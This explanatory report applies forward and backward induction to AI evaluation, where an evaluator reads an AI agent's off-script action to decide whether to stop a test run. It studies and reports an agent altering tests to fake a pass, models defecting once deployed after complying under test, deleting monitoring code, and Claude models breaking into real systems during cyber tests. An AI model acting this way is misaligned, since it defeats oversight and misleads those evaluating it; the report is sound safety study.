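# Can an AI system's off-script action reveal its type? Forward induction and its fragility when payoffs are disputed

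## What could an unexpected action by an AI system tell its evaluator?

Forward induction is a rule of reasoning in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. A person who follows the rule treats another player's surprising move as deliberate where possible, and works out from it what that player wants and will probably do next. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) gives the example of bargaining, in which each side uses the offers so far to guess how much the other values a deal, while trying to hide its own valuation.

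An AI agent, a system that carries out a long series of actions such as running commands or editing files, sometimes does something that nobody planned for. An off-script action is one that the system's evaluator did not expect, given the task and her account of what the system wants. She might use forward induction to infer from such an action what kind of system she is dealing with, but there is reason for caution. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that forward-induction predictions can fail when players disagree even slightly about the possible payoffs. They write about economic agents and do not discuss AI. This report extends their work by treating their player 1 as an AI system and their player 2 as an evaluator, and all its conclusions about AI depend on that extension.

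### The AI system, the developer and the evaluator

Three parties matter. The AI system acts, and the evaluator watches and responds, for instance by stopping a test run. The developer trained the system and has its own account of the system's payoffs, which may differ from the evaluator's and may be the accurate one.

Developer and evaluator are often separate organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, reports that its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the test environments. According to the report, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed the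 open connection until a review in July. The misunderstanding was about the test environment, not Claude's values, but if two expert parties can believe different things about something as easy to check as a network connection, they can surely believe different things about a system's payoffs.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats AI evaluation as a game. In the simplest version, an evaluator tests one copy of a system, sees whether it complies or defects, and decides whether to deploy. If she deploys, a second copy acts in the real world. An aligned system tries to comply throughout, while a misaligned one would rather defect once it is in use.

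None of this requires an AI system to have desires or consciousness, as Kovařík and colleagues point out. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. Some weeds have evolved to look like the crop around them, because people pull up the ones that do not. Neither the car nor the weed deliberates, but we can describe what they do in strategic terms. Similarly, when we say an AI system "wants" something, we are using shorthand for payoffs that would explain its behaviour.

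### A game with three moves

In a sequential game the players move one after another. In the game below, each player also sees every earlier move before choosing.

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent a program that fails its tests and a list of tools for repairing it. The agent can follow the script by applying a routine patch, which ends the run, or go off script by opening a part of the system not mentioned in the task. If the evaluator sees it go off script, she can stop the run or let it continue. If she lets it continue, the agent makes the last choice. It can alter the tests so that the broken program seems to pass, which benefits the agent at her expense, or repair a deeper fault that the routine patch would have missed, which serves her interest.

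```
AI system
 |-- follows the script ............................ (2, 0)
 |-- goes off script
      Evaluator
       |-- stops the run ........................... (0, 0)
       |-- lets it continue
            AI system
             |-- takes the gain .................... (2, -1)
             |-- finishes in her interest .......... (1, 1)
```

The first number in each pair is the AI system's payoff and the second is the evaluator's. The moves and numbers come from Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, whose players "advance" or "go down"; the failing program is only an illustration. The game has the same shape as a three-move centipede game. Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses it to explain the same kind of reasoning.

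A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. It reflects only that player's own evaluation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. In the story, a routine patch gives the agent full credit, a payoff of 2, and gives the evaluator 0. If the run is stopped, both get 0. A faked pass also gives the agent 2, but the evaluator gets −1. The deeper repair is worth 1 to the evaluator and only 1 to the agent, perhaps because the agent's training penalised long runs.

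### Histories, strategies, types and state sets

A history is the record of moves up to some point in the game. The evaluator chooses at only one history, the one in which the AI system has just gone off script. The AI system chooses at the start, and at a second history if it goes off script and the evaluator lets it continue.

A strategy names a move for every history at which the player might have to choose, so the evaluator has two strategies and the AI system has four. One of the four is "follow the script, and take the gain if the last choice ever comes up". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of a strategy includes the move at the last choice, even though a system that follows the script never reaches it. Such moves matter because the evaluator's response to an off-script action depends on what she thinks the system would do next, even if the off-script action never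 happens.

A payoff state specifies how much each player values each outcome. The tree above shows one. If the AI system valued the deeper repair at 3 instead of 1, that would be a different payoff state with the same moves. An evaluator can read the permitted moves off the test set-up, but the set-up doesn't list what the system values. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin argue that the rules of an interaction can be common ground while each player's valuation of the outcomes is personal, so it is reasonable to let players disagree about payoffs while they agree on everything else.

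In 1967–68, the economist John Harsanyi described how to model players who are unsure about some part of the game. In his approach, an agent's type is what it privately knows or is, above all what it wants. Formally, a type consists of the player's payoffs and initial beliefs, including its beliefs about the other players' beliefs. In the evaluation game of Kovařík and colleagues, "aligned" and "misaligned" are labels for two types of AI system.

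In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's framework, a player can revise her beliefs during a game, but only within her state set, which contains every payoff state she will ever consider. Whatever she observes, she can't explain it with a state outside the set. She can, however, explain a surprising move with a state in the set to which she initially gave zero probability.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin illustrate the limit with a naval battle. In 1597 the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin faced more than 120 Japanese warships with 13 vessels, in a narrow strait where the current reverses abruptly every three hours. The Japanese commanders knew that Yi was skilled and that he knew the waters, so his decision to fight at such odds might have led them to ask what he knew that they did not. According to Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, the commanders had never thought of a reversing current, so they attacked, and they lost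 30 ships when the current turned. Similarly, no off-script action will lead an evaluator to a kind of AI system she has never conceived of.

A player is rational if its strategy gives it the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs, at each point in the game that the strategy can reach. A rational player can therefore have bad intentions or false beliefs. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical treatment of the idea, in 1967, and David Lewis with the first full philosophical one, in 1969. Standard models assume that the state set is common knowledge, which is a strong assumption about an evaluator and a developer who may never have discussed it.

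### When the evaluator should stop the run

Once the AI system has gone off script, stopping the run gives the evaluator 0 for certain. The value of letting it continue depends on the last move. Let p be the chance that the AI system takes the gain. Then letting it run is worth

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 2p.

Her expected payoff from continuing is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. For example, it is 0.4 at p = 0.3 and −0.6 at p = 0.8. So she should stop the run if she thinks the AI system will probably take the gain, and let it continue if she thinks it probably won't.

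The break-even point is one half because she stands to lose exactly as much as she stands to win. If the good ending were worth b to her and the bad one cost her c, the break-even point would be b / (b + c). When the possible harm is nine times the possible benefit, she should stop the run as soon as p exceeds one tenth. Kovařík and colleagues also suggest symmetric values for their deployment decision (0 for not deploying the system, and 1 or −1 depending on how it behaves once deployed). One half is convenient for studying the reasoning, but nobody should take it for a safety threshold.

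The AI system's payoff is 2 if it stays on script and also 2 at its best off-script outcome. Let q be the AI system's estimate of the chance that the evaluator lets the run continue. Going off script and then taking the gain is worth 2q, which is at most 2, so an AI system with these payoffs has no positive reason to leave the script. It is indifferent only when it is certain that the evaluator will let the run continue. Even the smallest change to either payoff breaks this tie, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's result about disagreement depends on such a change.

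### A choice with a reason, or a slip

What the evaluator does after an off-script action depends on p, which depends on how she reads the action. She can read it as a choice made for a reason, which carries information about the AI system's type, or as a slip, which carries no information about what the system values or will do next.

If the evaluator reads the action as a slip, her account of the payoffs doesn't change. In that account, the AI system values the faked pass at 2 and the deeper repair at 1. If she also expects it to choose rationally from here on, she sets p at or near 1 and stops the run.

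Now suppose she looks for a reason, and her state set includes the state in which the AI system values the deeper repair at 3. Such a system had a good reason to leave the script if it expected her to let it continue, and it will finish in her interest. If she gives that state a probability of w and the original state the rest, then p is 1 − w, and she should let the run continue once w passes one half. The reading that sounds more forgiving therefore leads to the harsher response. The result could differ with other states in her set. For example, if the only reason she could find were that the system values the faked pass at 3, she would stop the run on either reading.

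In practice, however, a mistake often calls for a lighter response than a deliberate act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an essay on how to investigate such incidents, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and costlier measures. The essay defines a bad action as misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

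A mistake in that sense can be a deliberate choice, unlike a slip in the game-theoretic sense. For example, a model might delete monitoring code to speed up a program because it has a false belief about what the code is for. An evaluator who has ruled out a slip therefore cannot yet conclude that the model is misaligned. A related research paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), starts from the point that a worrying action can come from confusion and that the action alone therefore does not establish misalignment.

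A defection is weaker evidence of misalignment if an aligned system could also defect by mistake. In one of their models, Kovařík and colleagues suppose that a misaligned system defects on 1% of tests, that an aligned system never does, and that the two are equally likely beforehand. A single defection would then prove that the system is misaligned. If an aligned system slipped on 0.1% of tests, a defection on a given test would leave odds of ten to one that the system is misaligned. If it slipped on 1% of tests, both types would defect equally often, so a defection would not change the odds.

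Investigators can change their minds about which explanation of an action is right, even when they have full transcripts. In its July report, Anthropic judged the three break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that Claude had believed it was inside a simulation. Most of the remedies it listed concerned the test environments and how they were monitored. In September 2026, after studying the same incidents more closely, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. It attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, and added tests for both to its pre-release checks.

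## How does forward induction get from a surprising move to a type?

An evaluator who looks for a reason behind an off-script action needs a way to decide which reasons to accept. Forward induction began as an informal answer to that problem, and game theorists took about twenty years to make it exact. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, traces the idea to Elon Kohlberg, who described it to colleagues in 1980 and at a conference in 1981. It reached the wider field through a 1986 paper by Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. In a speech imagined in that paper, a player who could have left the game with a safe payoff tells the other player, "I had the opportunity to get 2 for sure", says he chose to play on anyway, and advises her to think carefully before she decides.

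Suppose Bob can take a safe payoff of 2 or enter a second stage with Ann, where he picks Left or Right while she picks Up or Down, and neither sees the other's choice. Up with Left gives Ann 4 and Bob 1. Down with Right gives Ann 1 and Bob 4. Any other combination gives both of them nothing. If Bob enters, Ann should conclude that he plans to play Right, because entering and playing Left could earn him at most 1, less than the 2 he gave up. Her best reply is Down, and if Bob foresees this, he enters and gets 4. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, work through a game of this shape in three rounds, first ruling out entering and playing Left, then Ann's Up, then Bob's safe option.

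Two lines of research grew out of the idea. One uses it to rule out implausible equilibria, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. The other, which David Pearce began in 1984 and Pierpaolo Battigalli reworked in 1997, doesn't assume equilibrium and instead identifies the strategies that survive repeated reasoning about rational play. Both depend on how a player revises her beliefs when something unexpected happens.

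### Strong belief

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) gives the standard account of that change of mind. A player strongly believes a claim if she is certain of it at every history consistent with it. That is, she starts the game convinced of the claim and stays convinced until the evidence contradicts it.

Strong belief in rationality means that a player keeps believing the other player is rational at every history that a rational player could have reached. This is a stronger condition than certainty at the start, which would still allow Ann to begin the game sure that Bob is rational, see him enter, and decide that he is irrational. Strong belief rules this out because a rational Bob might enter in order to play Right.

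A player can strongly believe a detailed hypothesis without strongly believing its parts. Suppose Ann's hypothesis is that Bob is rational and expects her to play Up. A rational Bob with that expectation would take the safe 2. When he enters instead, the hypothesis is false, but the definition of strong belief doesn't specify which half Ann should give up, so she might stop believing that he is rational.

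Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a series of hypotheses, each more demanding than the one before. The least demanding is that the other player is rational. The next is that he is rational and strongly believes that his opponent is rational, and so on. After each move, a player keeps the most demanding hypothesis that still fits what she has seen. Battigalli had named this the best-rationalization principle in 1996, because the player credits the other with as much strategic sophistication as the evidence allows.

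### Extensive-form rationalizability, round by round

Extensive-form rationalizability turns the principle into a procedure for eliminating strategies. (A game's "extensive form" is its tree of moves.) In the version that Battigalli and Siniscalchi use for games with uncertain payoffs, the procedure eliminates pairs, each consisting of a strategy and a payoff type (one possible set of payoffs for that player).

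1. Start with every possible pair for every player.
2. In each round, keep a pair only if some beliefs would make its strategy a best choice for its payoff type, at every history that the strategy can reach. These beliefs must meet one condition. At any history that the other player could reach with a pair still on the list, the player must be certain that he is using one of those pairs.
3. Stop when a round removes nothing.

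Sometimes no strategy that survives the later rounds reaches a given history. The player then bases her beliefs on the last round that left a strategy reaching it. If even the first round left none, no rational choice could have led to that history, and she may believe anything her state set allows about what the other player wants and will do next.

In the three-move game from the previous section, suppose first that everyone knows the payoffs.

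Round 1 eliminates the strategy of going off script and finishing in the evaluator's interest, because taking the gain gives the AI system a higher payoff. Going off script and taking the gain is a best choice only if the system is certain that the evaluator will let it continue (q = 1). The procedure permits this extreme belief, so the strategy survives, as do both on-script strategies and both of the evaluator's strategies.

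In round 2, the only strategy on the AI system's list that leads to the evaluator's decision is to go off script and take the gain. Once she sees the off-script action, she must be certain that the system is following that strategy. Letting it continue is then worth −1 to her and stopping is worth 0, so she stops the run.

In round 3, the AI system is certain that she will stop it, so q = 0. Going off script is now worth 0 and following the script is worth 2, so the system follows the script. No later round removes anything else. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin reach the same result for their version of the game.

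After round 3 no surviving strategy leads to the evaluator's decision, but she still plans to stop the run because she falls back on what she learned in round 1. At the start she expects the system to be rational and to foresee her response. If it leaves the script anyway, she still believes it chose rationally but no longer believes it foresaw her response. Because there is only one payoff state, she learns nothing new from the action about what the system wants, only that it believed she would let it continue. Initial beliefs are part of an agent's type, so she has inferred something about the system's type, though probably not what an evaluator most wants to know.

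If following the script were worth 3 to the AI system, the evaluator would learn nothing from the procedure. The system could then never do better by going off script, whatever it believed, so round 1 would remove every strategy that goes off script. After an off-script action, the evaluator could expect the system either to take the gain or to finish in her interest, so she could reasonably stop the run or let it continue. Either response would be harmless in this game as long as everyone knew the payoffs, because the system would follow the script whatever it expected her to do.

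If the evaluator's state set also includes the type that values the deeper repair at 3, two explanations of the off-script action survive round 1. Either the system is of the original type, was certain she would let it continue, and will take the gain, or it values the repair at 3, thought there was at least a two-thirds chance she would let it continue, and will finish in her interest. The evaluator has to be certain that one of these is true, but the procedure doesn't specify how to weigh them, so stopping and continuing both survive. To single out one type, she needs to compare the off-script action with what each type would have got from the expected one.

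### Beer, quiche and the intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps proposed a test of this kind for signalling games in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). In these games, a sender who knows her own type chooses a message, and a receiver who sees the message but not the type chooses a response. In their best-known example, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. She has beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver sees which she has and decides whether to fight her. As Bearman (2023) describes the example in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, the receiver wants to fight only a weak opponent.

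Strong senders prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) gives the sender a payoff of 1 for her preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight, so both types care more about avoiding a fight than about what they eat. The receiver gets 1 for fighting a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In each cell below, the sender's payoff comes first.

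| Sender's type and breakfast | Receiver fights | Receiver does not fight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which both types have the same breakfast. In one, both have beer and the receiver would fight anyone who had quiche. In the other, both have quiche and the receiver would fight anyone who had beer. The quiche equilibrium depends on the receiver taking beer as a sign of weakness. The definition of equilibrium allows that belief because nobody drinks beer in this equilibrium, so the belief is never tested.

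The intuitive criterion does forbid it. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) describes the test as two steps, one that assumes the best case for the sender and one that assumes the worst.

1. Ask which types could gain from the unexpected message if the receiver responded as well as they could hope. In the quiche equilibrium the weak type already gets 3, and beer could bring her at most 2, so she has no reason to drink it. The strong type gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. Only the strong type remains.
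2. Suppose the receiver believes that the message came from one of the remaining types, and find the worst response that any such belief could justify. Here he is certain that the sender is strong, so he doesn't fight. The strong type gets 3 from beer, which beats her 2 from quiche. She will switch, and the quiche equilibrium fails the test.

The beer equilibrium passes. The strong type gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so she drops out at step 1. The weak type gets 2 and could get up to 3 from quiche. A receiver who sees quiche therefore concludes that the sender is weak and fights. This would leave the weak type with 1, so neither type switches. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents the reasoning as another imagined speech, in which the sender asks the receiver to believe that she is one of the types that could gain, because otherwise she would have had no reason to send the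 message.

The same test applies to the three-move game with two payoff types. In one equilibrium, both types follow the script and each get 2, and the evaluator would stop any run that left the script. By leaving it, the type that values the repair at 3 could get 3, while the original type could get at most 2. The criterion excludes a type only if leaving would certainly make it worse off, so it doesn't exclude the original type, which could do equally well. The evaluator may still suspect the original type and stop the run, so the equilibrium passes. If following the script were worth 2.1 to both types, the original type would certainly lose by leaving it. The evaluator would then have to conclude that she faced the type that values the repair, and let it continue.

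Cho and Kreps called their criterion "not completely intuitive". They warned, in a passage that Battigalli and Siniscalchi quote, that it depends heavily on common knowledge of the equilibrium outcome and treats any departure as a conscious attempt to break that equilibrium. In an AI evaluation, the system and the evaluator would therefore both have to know what counts as following the script and what each type of system gets from following it.

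### Why an evaluator might trust the rule

The best argument for forward induction is that it uses all the evidence. What a player gave up to make a move is information about her, and an observer who calls the move a mistake ignores that information, even when there is an obvious good reason for the move. Under forward induction, he can call it a mistake only if he can find no reason for it. An evaluator who follows this rule will not excuse a harmful action as an accident if some type of system had a motive for it.

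*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) describes a case in which the simplest explanation of a surprising move is a poor one. Player 1 was supposed to stay out of a game, and to play R if he ever found himself inside, but he goes in. The explanation that changes his plan least is that he will still play R. But going in and playing R is strictly dominated, meaning another strategy would give him a higher payoff whatever player 2 did. Going in to play L departs further from his plan but is not dominated. The paper treats the belief that he will play L as more compelling because it gives him a reason for going in.

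The rule can also work with less information than the numbers above provide. Guarino shows that an outside observer can apply forward induction knowing only how each player ranks the outcomes, without knowing how much risk the player would accept to reach a better one. For example, an evaluator might know that a system prefers full credit to partial credit, but not how much risk it would take to get full credit. The players' rankings still have to be common knowledge among them.

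Somewhat reassuringly, Battigalli proved in 1997 that extensive-form rationalizability leads to the same outcome as backward induction in games where players see every earlier move and no relevant payoffs tie. The theorem doesn't cover the three-move game, because following the script and taking the gain both give the AI system a payoff of 2, but the two methods happen to lead to the same outcome there too.

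Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that the best-rationalization principle rests on strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs. They spell out these assumptions so that users can judge whether they are plausible in a given case, and they do not recommend the procedure for every situation.

### The conflict with correct beliefs

In an equilibrium, players' beliefs about one another are correct. Perea, in *Forward Induction Reasoning versus Equilibrium Reasoning*, points out that a player who uses equilibrium reasoning must believe that her opponent is always right about what she believes. He argues that this belief is incompatible with forward induction in most dynamic games of interest, and that anyone who wants to model forward induction properly should give up the equilibrium framework.

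In the three-move game, an AI system of the original type would go off script only if it were certain that the evaluator would let it continue. She would do that only if she thought it no more than 50% likely to take the gain. But if she reads the action as rational, she is certain that the system will take the gain. She can then explain the action as rational only by concluding that the system was wrong about her.

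The intuitive criterion keeps the equilibrium and changes only the beliefs that follow unexpected messages, which exposes it to an objection from the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Zeng explains the objection with a job market. Low-ability workers are worth 1 to a firm and high-ability workers 2, and firms pay what they expect a worker to be worth. Education doesn't affect productivity, but a given amount costs low-ability workers twice as much as high-ability ones. Suppose only 1% of workers have low ability and nobody buys education. Every worker then earns 1.99.

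Under this arrangement, a worker could buy a small amount of education, which would cost a low-ability worker 0.015 and a high-ability worker 0.0075. Even at the top wage of 2, a low-ability worker who bought it would end up with 1.985, less than the 1.99 they get without it, while a high-ability worker would end up with 1.9925. The intuitive criterion therefore requires firms to attribute the education to high ability. High-ability workers would then gain by buying it, so the equilibrium fails. In the only outcome that passes, high-ability workers each spend 0.5 on education to set themselves apart. They end up with 1.5 and low-ability workers with 1, so everyone is worse off than at 1.99.

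Stiglitz objects that the inference undermines itself. If firms take a little education as proof of high ability, they must take its absence as a sign of low ability and pay uneducated workers 1. Low-ability workers would then buy the education too, since 1.985 is much better than 1, and education would no longer be evidence of high ability. An evaluator faces the same problem if she decides that only a trustworthy system would make a certain unrequested repair. Systems that follow the script then look less trustworthy, and if untrustworthy systems can foresee her reasoning, they have a new reason to make the repair.

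### Which explanations to admit

A player can rationally explain a surprising move only with beliefs and payoffs she considers possible. Battigalli and Friedenberg show how much this limit matters by placing Bob's choice between a safe payoff and a second stage with Ann in a society with a "lady's choice" convention. Everyone there is sure that a woman in Ann's position plays Up, hoping for her best payoff, 4, and everyone knows that everyone is sure of it.

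Under this convention, Bob always does best to stay out and take his safe payoff. If he enters, Ann can't find any belief that would make his choice rational, because nobody in that society could expect her to play Down. Strong belief in his rationality then doesn't restrict what she may think, so she may play Up or Down. If the players instead consider every possible belief, the earlier argument holds, so Bob enters and plays Right, and Ann plays Down. Both analyses apply forward induction correctly, but allowing more beliefs rules out the outcome in which Bob stays out.

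Battigalli and Siniscalchi prefer to admit every possible belief, so that no hidden restriction distorts the argument. That is sensible in theory, but real evaluators and AI systems may share conventions. Suppose everyone knows that evaluators stop 1% of off-script runs at random. No AI system could then be certain of being allowed to continue, so q could be at most 0.99. Going off script would be worth at most 1.98 to a system of the original type, less than the 2 it gets from the script. If the evaluator's state set contained only that type, she would have no rational explanation for an off-script action, and forward induction would no longer give her a reason to stop the run.

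The inference also depends on where the player thinks the game began. Meier and Perea (2024), in *Forward Induction in a Backward Inductive Manner*, consider a player who learns that the game she thought she was playing was preceded by moves she hadn't known about. They show that under extensive-form rationalizability this news can completely overturn her earlier reasoning rather than just refine it, and they propose a version of rationalizability that avoids the problem. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) examines a related but more cautious procedure, with results that extend to games in which players are unaware of some possibilities. An evaluator who starts reading a long transcript at the first alarming command is in a similar position, because the earlier steps might reverse her view of the system.

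## What does backward induction make of the same move?

Under forward induction, an evaluator's response to an off-script action depends on why she thinks the system took it. Under backward induction, she starts from the last choice in the game and works towards the first, asking at each point what a rational player would do from there on, so she can choose a response without explaining the action.

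In the three-move game with known payoffs, the AI system makes the last choice. It gets 2 from taking the gain and 1 from finishing in the evaluator's interest, so it takes the gain. One move earlier, the evaluator would get −1 by letting the run continue and 0 by stopping it, so she stops it. At the start, the system would therefore get 0 by leaving the script and 2 by following it, so it follows the script.

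Forward induction led to the same moves, but only because the evaluator could find a reason for the off-script action. If following the script is worth 3 to the system, she can find no such reason, and forward induction permits either response. Under backward induction, she should still stop, because the change doesn't affect the last two steps of the calculation.

### Backward rationalizability

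Catonini and Penta (2024) point out in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* that backward induction is strictly defined only for games in which players see every earlier move, know all the payoffs and face no relevant ties. An evaluator who is unsure what the system values doesn't know what its last choice will be, so she can't work back from it.

Backward rationalizability extends the idea to such cases. Antonio Penta (2011, 2015) and Andrés Perea developed it independently. In *Belief in the opponents' future rationality* (2014), Perea requires a player to believe, at every stage of the game, that the others will choose rationally in the future. She must also believe that they believe this about one another, and so on.

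Catonini and Penta's version allows for uncertain payoffs. Like extensive-form rationalizability, it starts with every pair of a strategy and a payoff type and removes pairs round by round. A pair survives a round only if some beliefs would make its strategy a best choice for its payoff type at every history, including histories the strategy would prevent. At each history, the player must expect the others to continue as some remaining pair would.

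The pair on the list only has to match what the other player does from now on. Extensive-form rationalizability also requires the pair to be one that could have led to the current history, whenever such a pair exists.

In the three-move game with known payoffs, round 1 of elimination removes both of the AI system's strategies that end with it acting in the evaluator's interest. In round 2, the evaluator must therefore expect the system to take the gain, so she stops the run. In round 3, the system expects to be stopped, so it follows the script.

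The test has to cover the histories that a strategy would prevent. Otherwise, "follow the script, and finish in her interest if the last choice comes up" would survive, because a system that follows the script never makes the last choice. The evaluator could then expect that ending and let the run continue. The definition printed in Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's paper covers only the histories that a strategy can reach, so their prediction for this game needs the stricter test.

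Catonini and Penta also prove that the predictions from any history onwards match those for a separate game that starts there, with nothing assumed about the players' initial beliefs about types. So an evaluator who starts reading a transcript at the first alarming command can work out which continuations the rule permits without knowing what came before. The earlier steps may still change how likely she thinks each continuation is.

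### A plan and a departure from it

Backward induction assumes that a system will play rationally even after an irrational move. The usual justification comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1975 modelled unexpected moves as the result of a trembling hand. The player intends one move but accidentally makes another, and the accident doesn't make later ones more likely.

*Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) makes this precise by separating what a player plans from what she does. Most earlier models assume that players always do what they plan, which rules out slips. In this model, a player's plan is her beliefs about her own future moves. She is rational if her plan is optimal given her beliefs and she carries it out.

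Battigalli and De Vito then assume that everyone believes, whatever has happened so far, that the others planned optimally and will follow their plans from now on. If this is common belief at every history, players who carry out their plans use only strategies that backward rationalizability permits. No observed move can refute the assumption, because players can always interpret a move that doesn't fit an optimal plan as a departure from that plan.

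One of their examples has the same structure as the earlier game, in which Bob either takes a safe 2 or enters a second stage with Ann. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob expects her to play Up. She is then also sure that he plans to take the 2, and to play Left if he does reach the second stage, since Left gives him 1 against Up and Right gives him 0. If Bob enters, Ann can conclude that he failed to carry out the first part of his plan but will carry out the rest. She then expects Left and plays Up, whereas under forward induction she would expect Right and play Down.

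Separating plans from actions also explains why an evaluator who reads the off-script action as a slip still stops the run. She expects the system to return to its plan, which was to take the gain if it reached the last choice.

She would let the run continue only if she thought the system would probably slip again. If its chance of slipping at the last choice is ε, then p, the chance that it takes the gain, is 1 − ε, and continuing is worth 2ε − 1 to her. That is −0.8 when ε = 0.1, and it is positive only when ε is greater than one half.

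When the evaluator reads an off-script action as a slip, she keeps her existing opinion of the system, whether good or bad. That reading leads to a harsh response here because of what she already believed about the payoffs. Suppose instead she had been sure the system valued the deeper repair at 3, and had expected it to follow the script only because it thought she would stop it. If she then read the off-script action as a slip, she would let the run continue, because she would expect the system to finish in her interest.

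### Slip or mistaken belief

Backward rationalizability allows the observer to treat the move as a slip but doesn't require it. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show this in a second example with the same three moves but two payoff states, θ1 and θ2. The mover knows the state and the observer doesn't. In each cell below, the mover's payoff comes first.

| What happens | State θ1 | State θ2 |
|---|---|---|
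| Mover goes down at once | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Mover advances, observer goes down | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Both advance, mover then goes down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both advance, mover advances again | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In θ1 the mover should go down at once, because that gives him 4 and advancing gives him at most 3. In θ2 he should advance, because going down at once gives him nothing. If he gets a last choice, he should advance again in either state.

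Suppose the observer initially gives θ2 positive probability, however small. She expects the mover to advance only in θ2, so when he does, she becomes certain of θ2. She then advances too, which gives her 2 instead of 0. So she learns the mover's type from his move even under backward induction.

Now suppose she had initially ruled out θ2. When the mover advances, she may conclude that he slipped and the state is θ1, in which case she goes down and gets 3. Or she may conclude that her own belief was wrong and the state is θ2, in which case she advances. Backward rationalizability permits either conclusion or any mixture. If r is the probability she now gives to θ2, her expected payoff is 3(1 − r) from going down and 2 from advancing, so she should advance if r is above one third.

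Forward induction would require her to conclude that the state is θ2, because her state set contains it and it gives the mover a reason to advance.

An observer who has some idea how often movers slip can do better than either rule. Suppose she initially thinks θ2 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and that a mover in θ1 advances by accident 1 time in 100. After he advances, the probability of θ2 is only about 9%, so she should go down. Under backward rationalizability, she would instead become certain of θ2 and advance, because the rule assigns no probability to slips beforehand.

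Catonini and Penta call the rule agnostic about surprising moves. They contrast it with subgame perfect equilibrium, a standard equilibrium version of backward induction. In that equilibrium, players treat every surprise as a mistake and never change their beliefs about one another's strategies, however many departures they see.

In one of their games, the observer has a cautious response that makes sense only if she is unsure whether the surprising move was a slip. After that move, the mover can choose n, which makes sense only if the move was a slip, s, which makes sense only if it was deliberate, or another option that fits both readings. One of the observer's responses gives her 3 against n and 0 against s, a second gives her 0 against n and 3 against s, and the cautious one gives her 2 against either. If she thinks n and s are equally likely, the cautious response gives her 2 on average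 and the others give her 1.5. An observer who always assumed a slip, or always assumed a deliberate choice, would never choose the cautious response. For an AI evaluator, that response might be to pause the run while someone investigates.

### Where the two rules agree

When everyone knows the payoffs, forward and backward induction agree more often than these examples suggest. Battigalli's 1997 theorem guarantees the same outcome if players see every earlier move and no relevant payoffs tie. Perea (2018), in *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome*, proves it in four steps:

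1. Extensive-form rationalizability amounts to repeating a single elimination operation, based on strong belief.
2. That operation has a limited form of monotonicity, which applies at histories that players can still reach.
3. As a result, the order in which strategies are eliminated doesn't affect the final outcomes.
4. Backward induction is one possible order, so it leads to the same outcome.

The theorem is about outcomes, meaning the moves that players actually make. The strategies can still differ, as Heifetz and Perea (2015) stress in an earlier proof, in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability*. Battigalli and De Vito give an example in which Ann and Bob take turns to stay in a game or leave it, with two turns each. Both rules predict that Ann leaves at once. If she stays in, Bob treats this as a slip under backward induction and leaves.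 Under forward induction, he looks for a reason and concludes that Ann naively expects him to stay in throughout. He therefore expects her to stay in again, so he stays in for now and leaves at his last turn.

The theorem guarantees agreement only about what happens when play goes as expected, so it is little help to an evaluator who has just seen an off-script action and needs to know how to respond.

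Meier and Perea combine the two rules by applying extensive-form rationalizability in stages, first to the last period of the game, then to the last two periods while keeping the earlier eliminations, and so on back to the start. This gives the same outcomes as ordinary extensive-form rationalizability, but uses only strategies that backward rationalizability permits.

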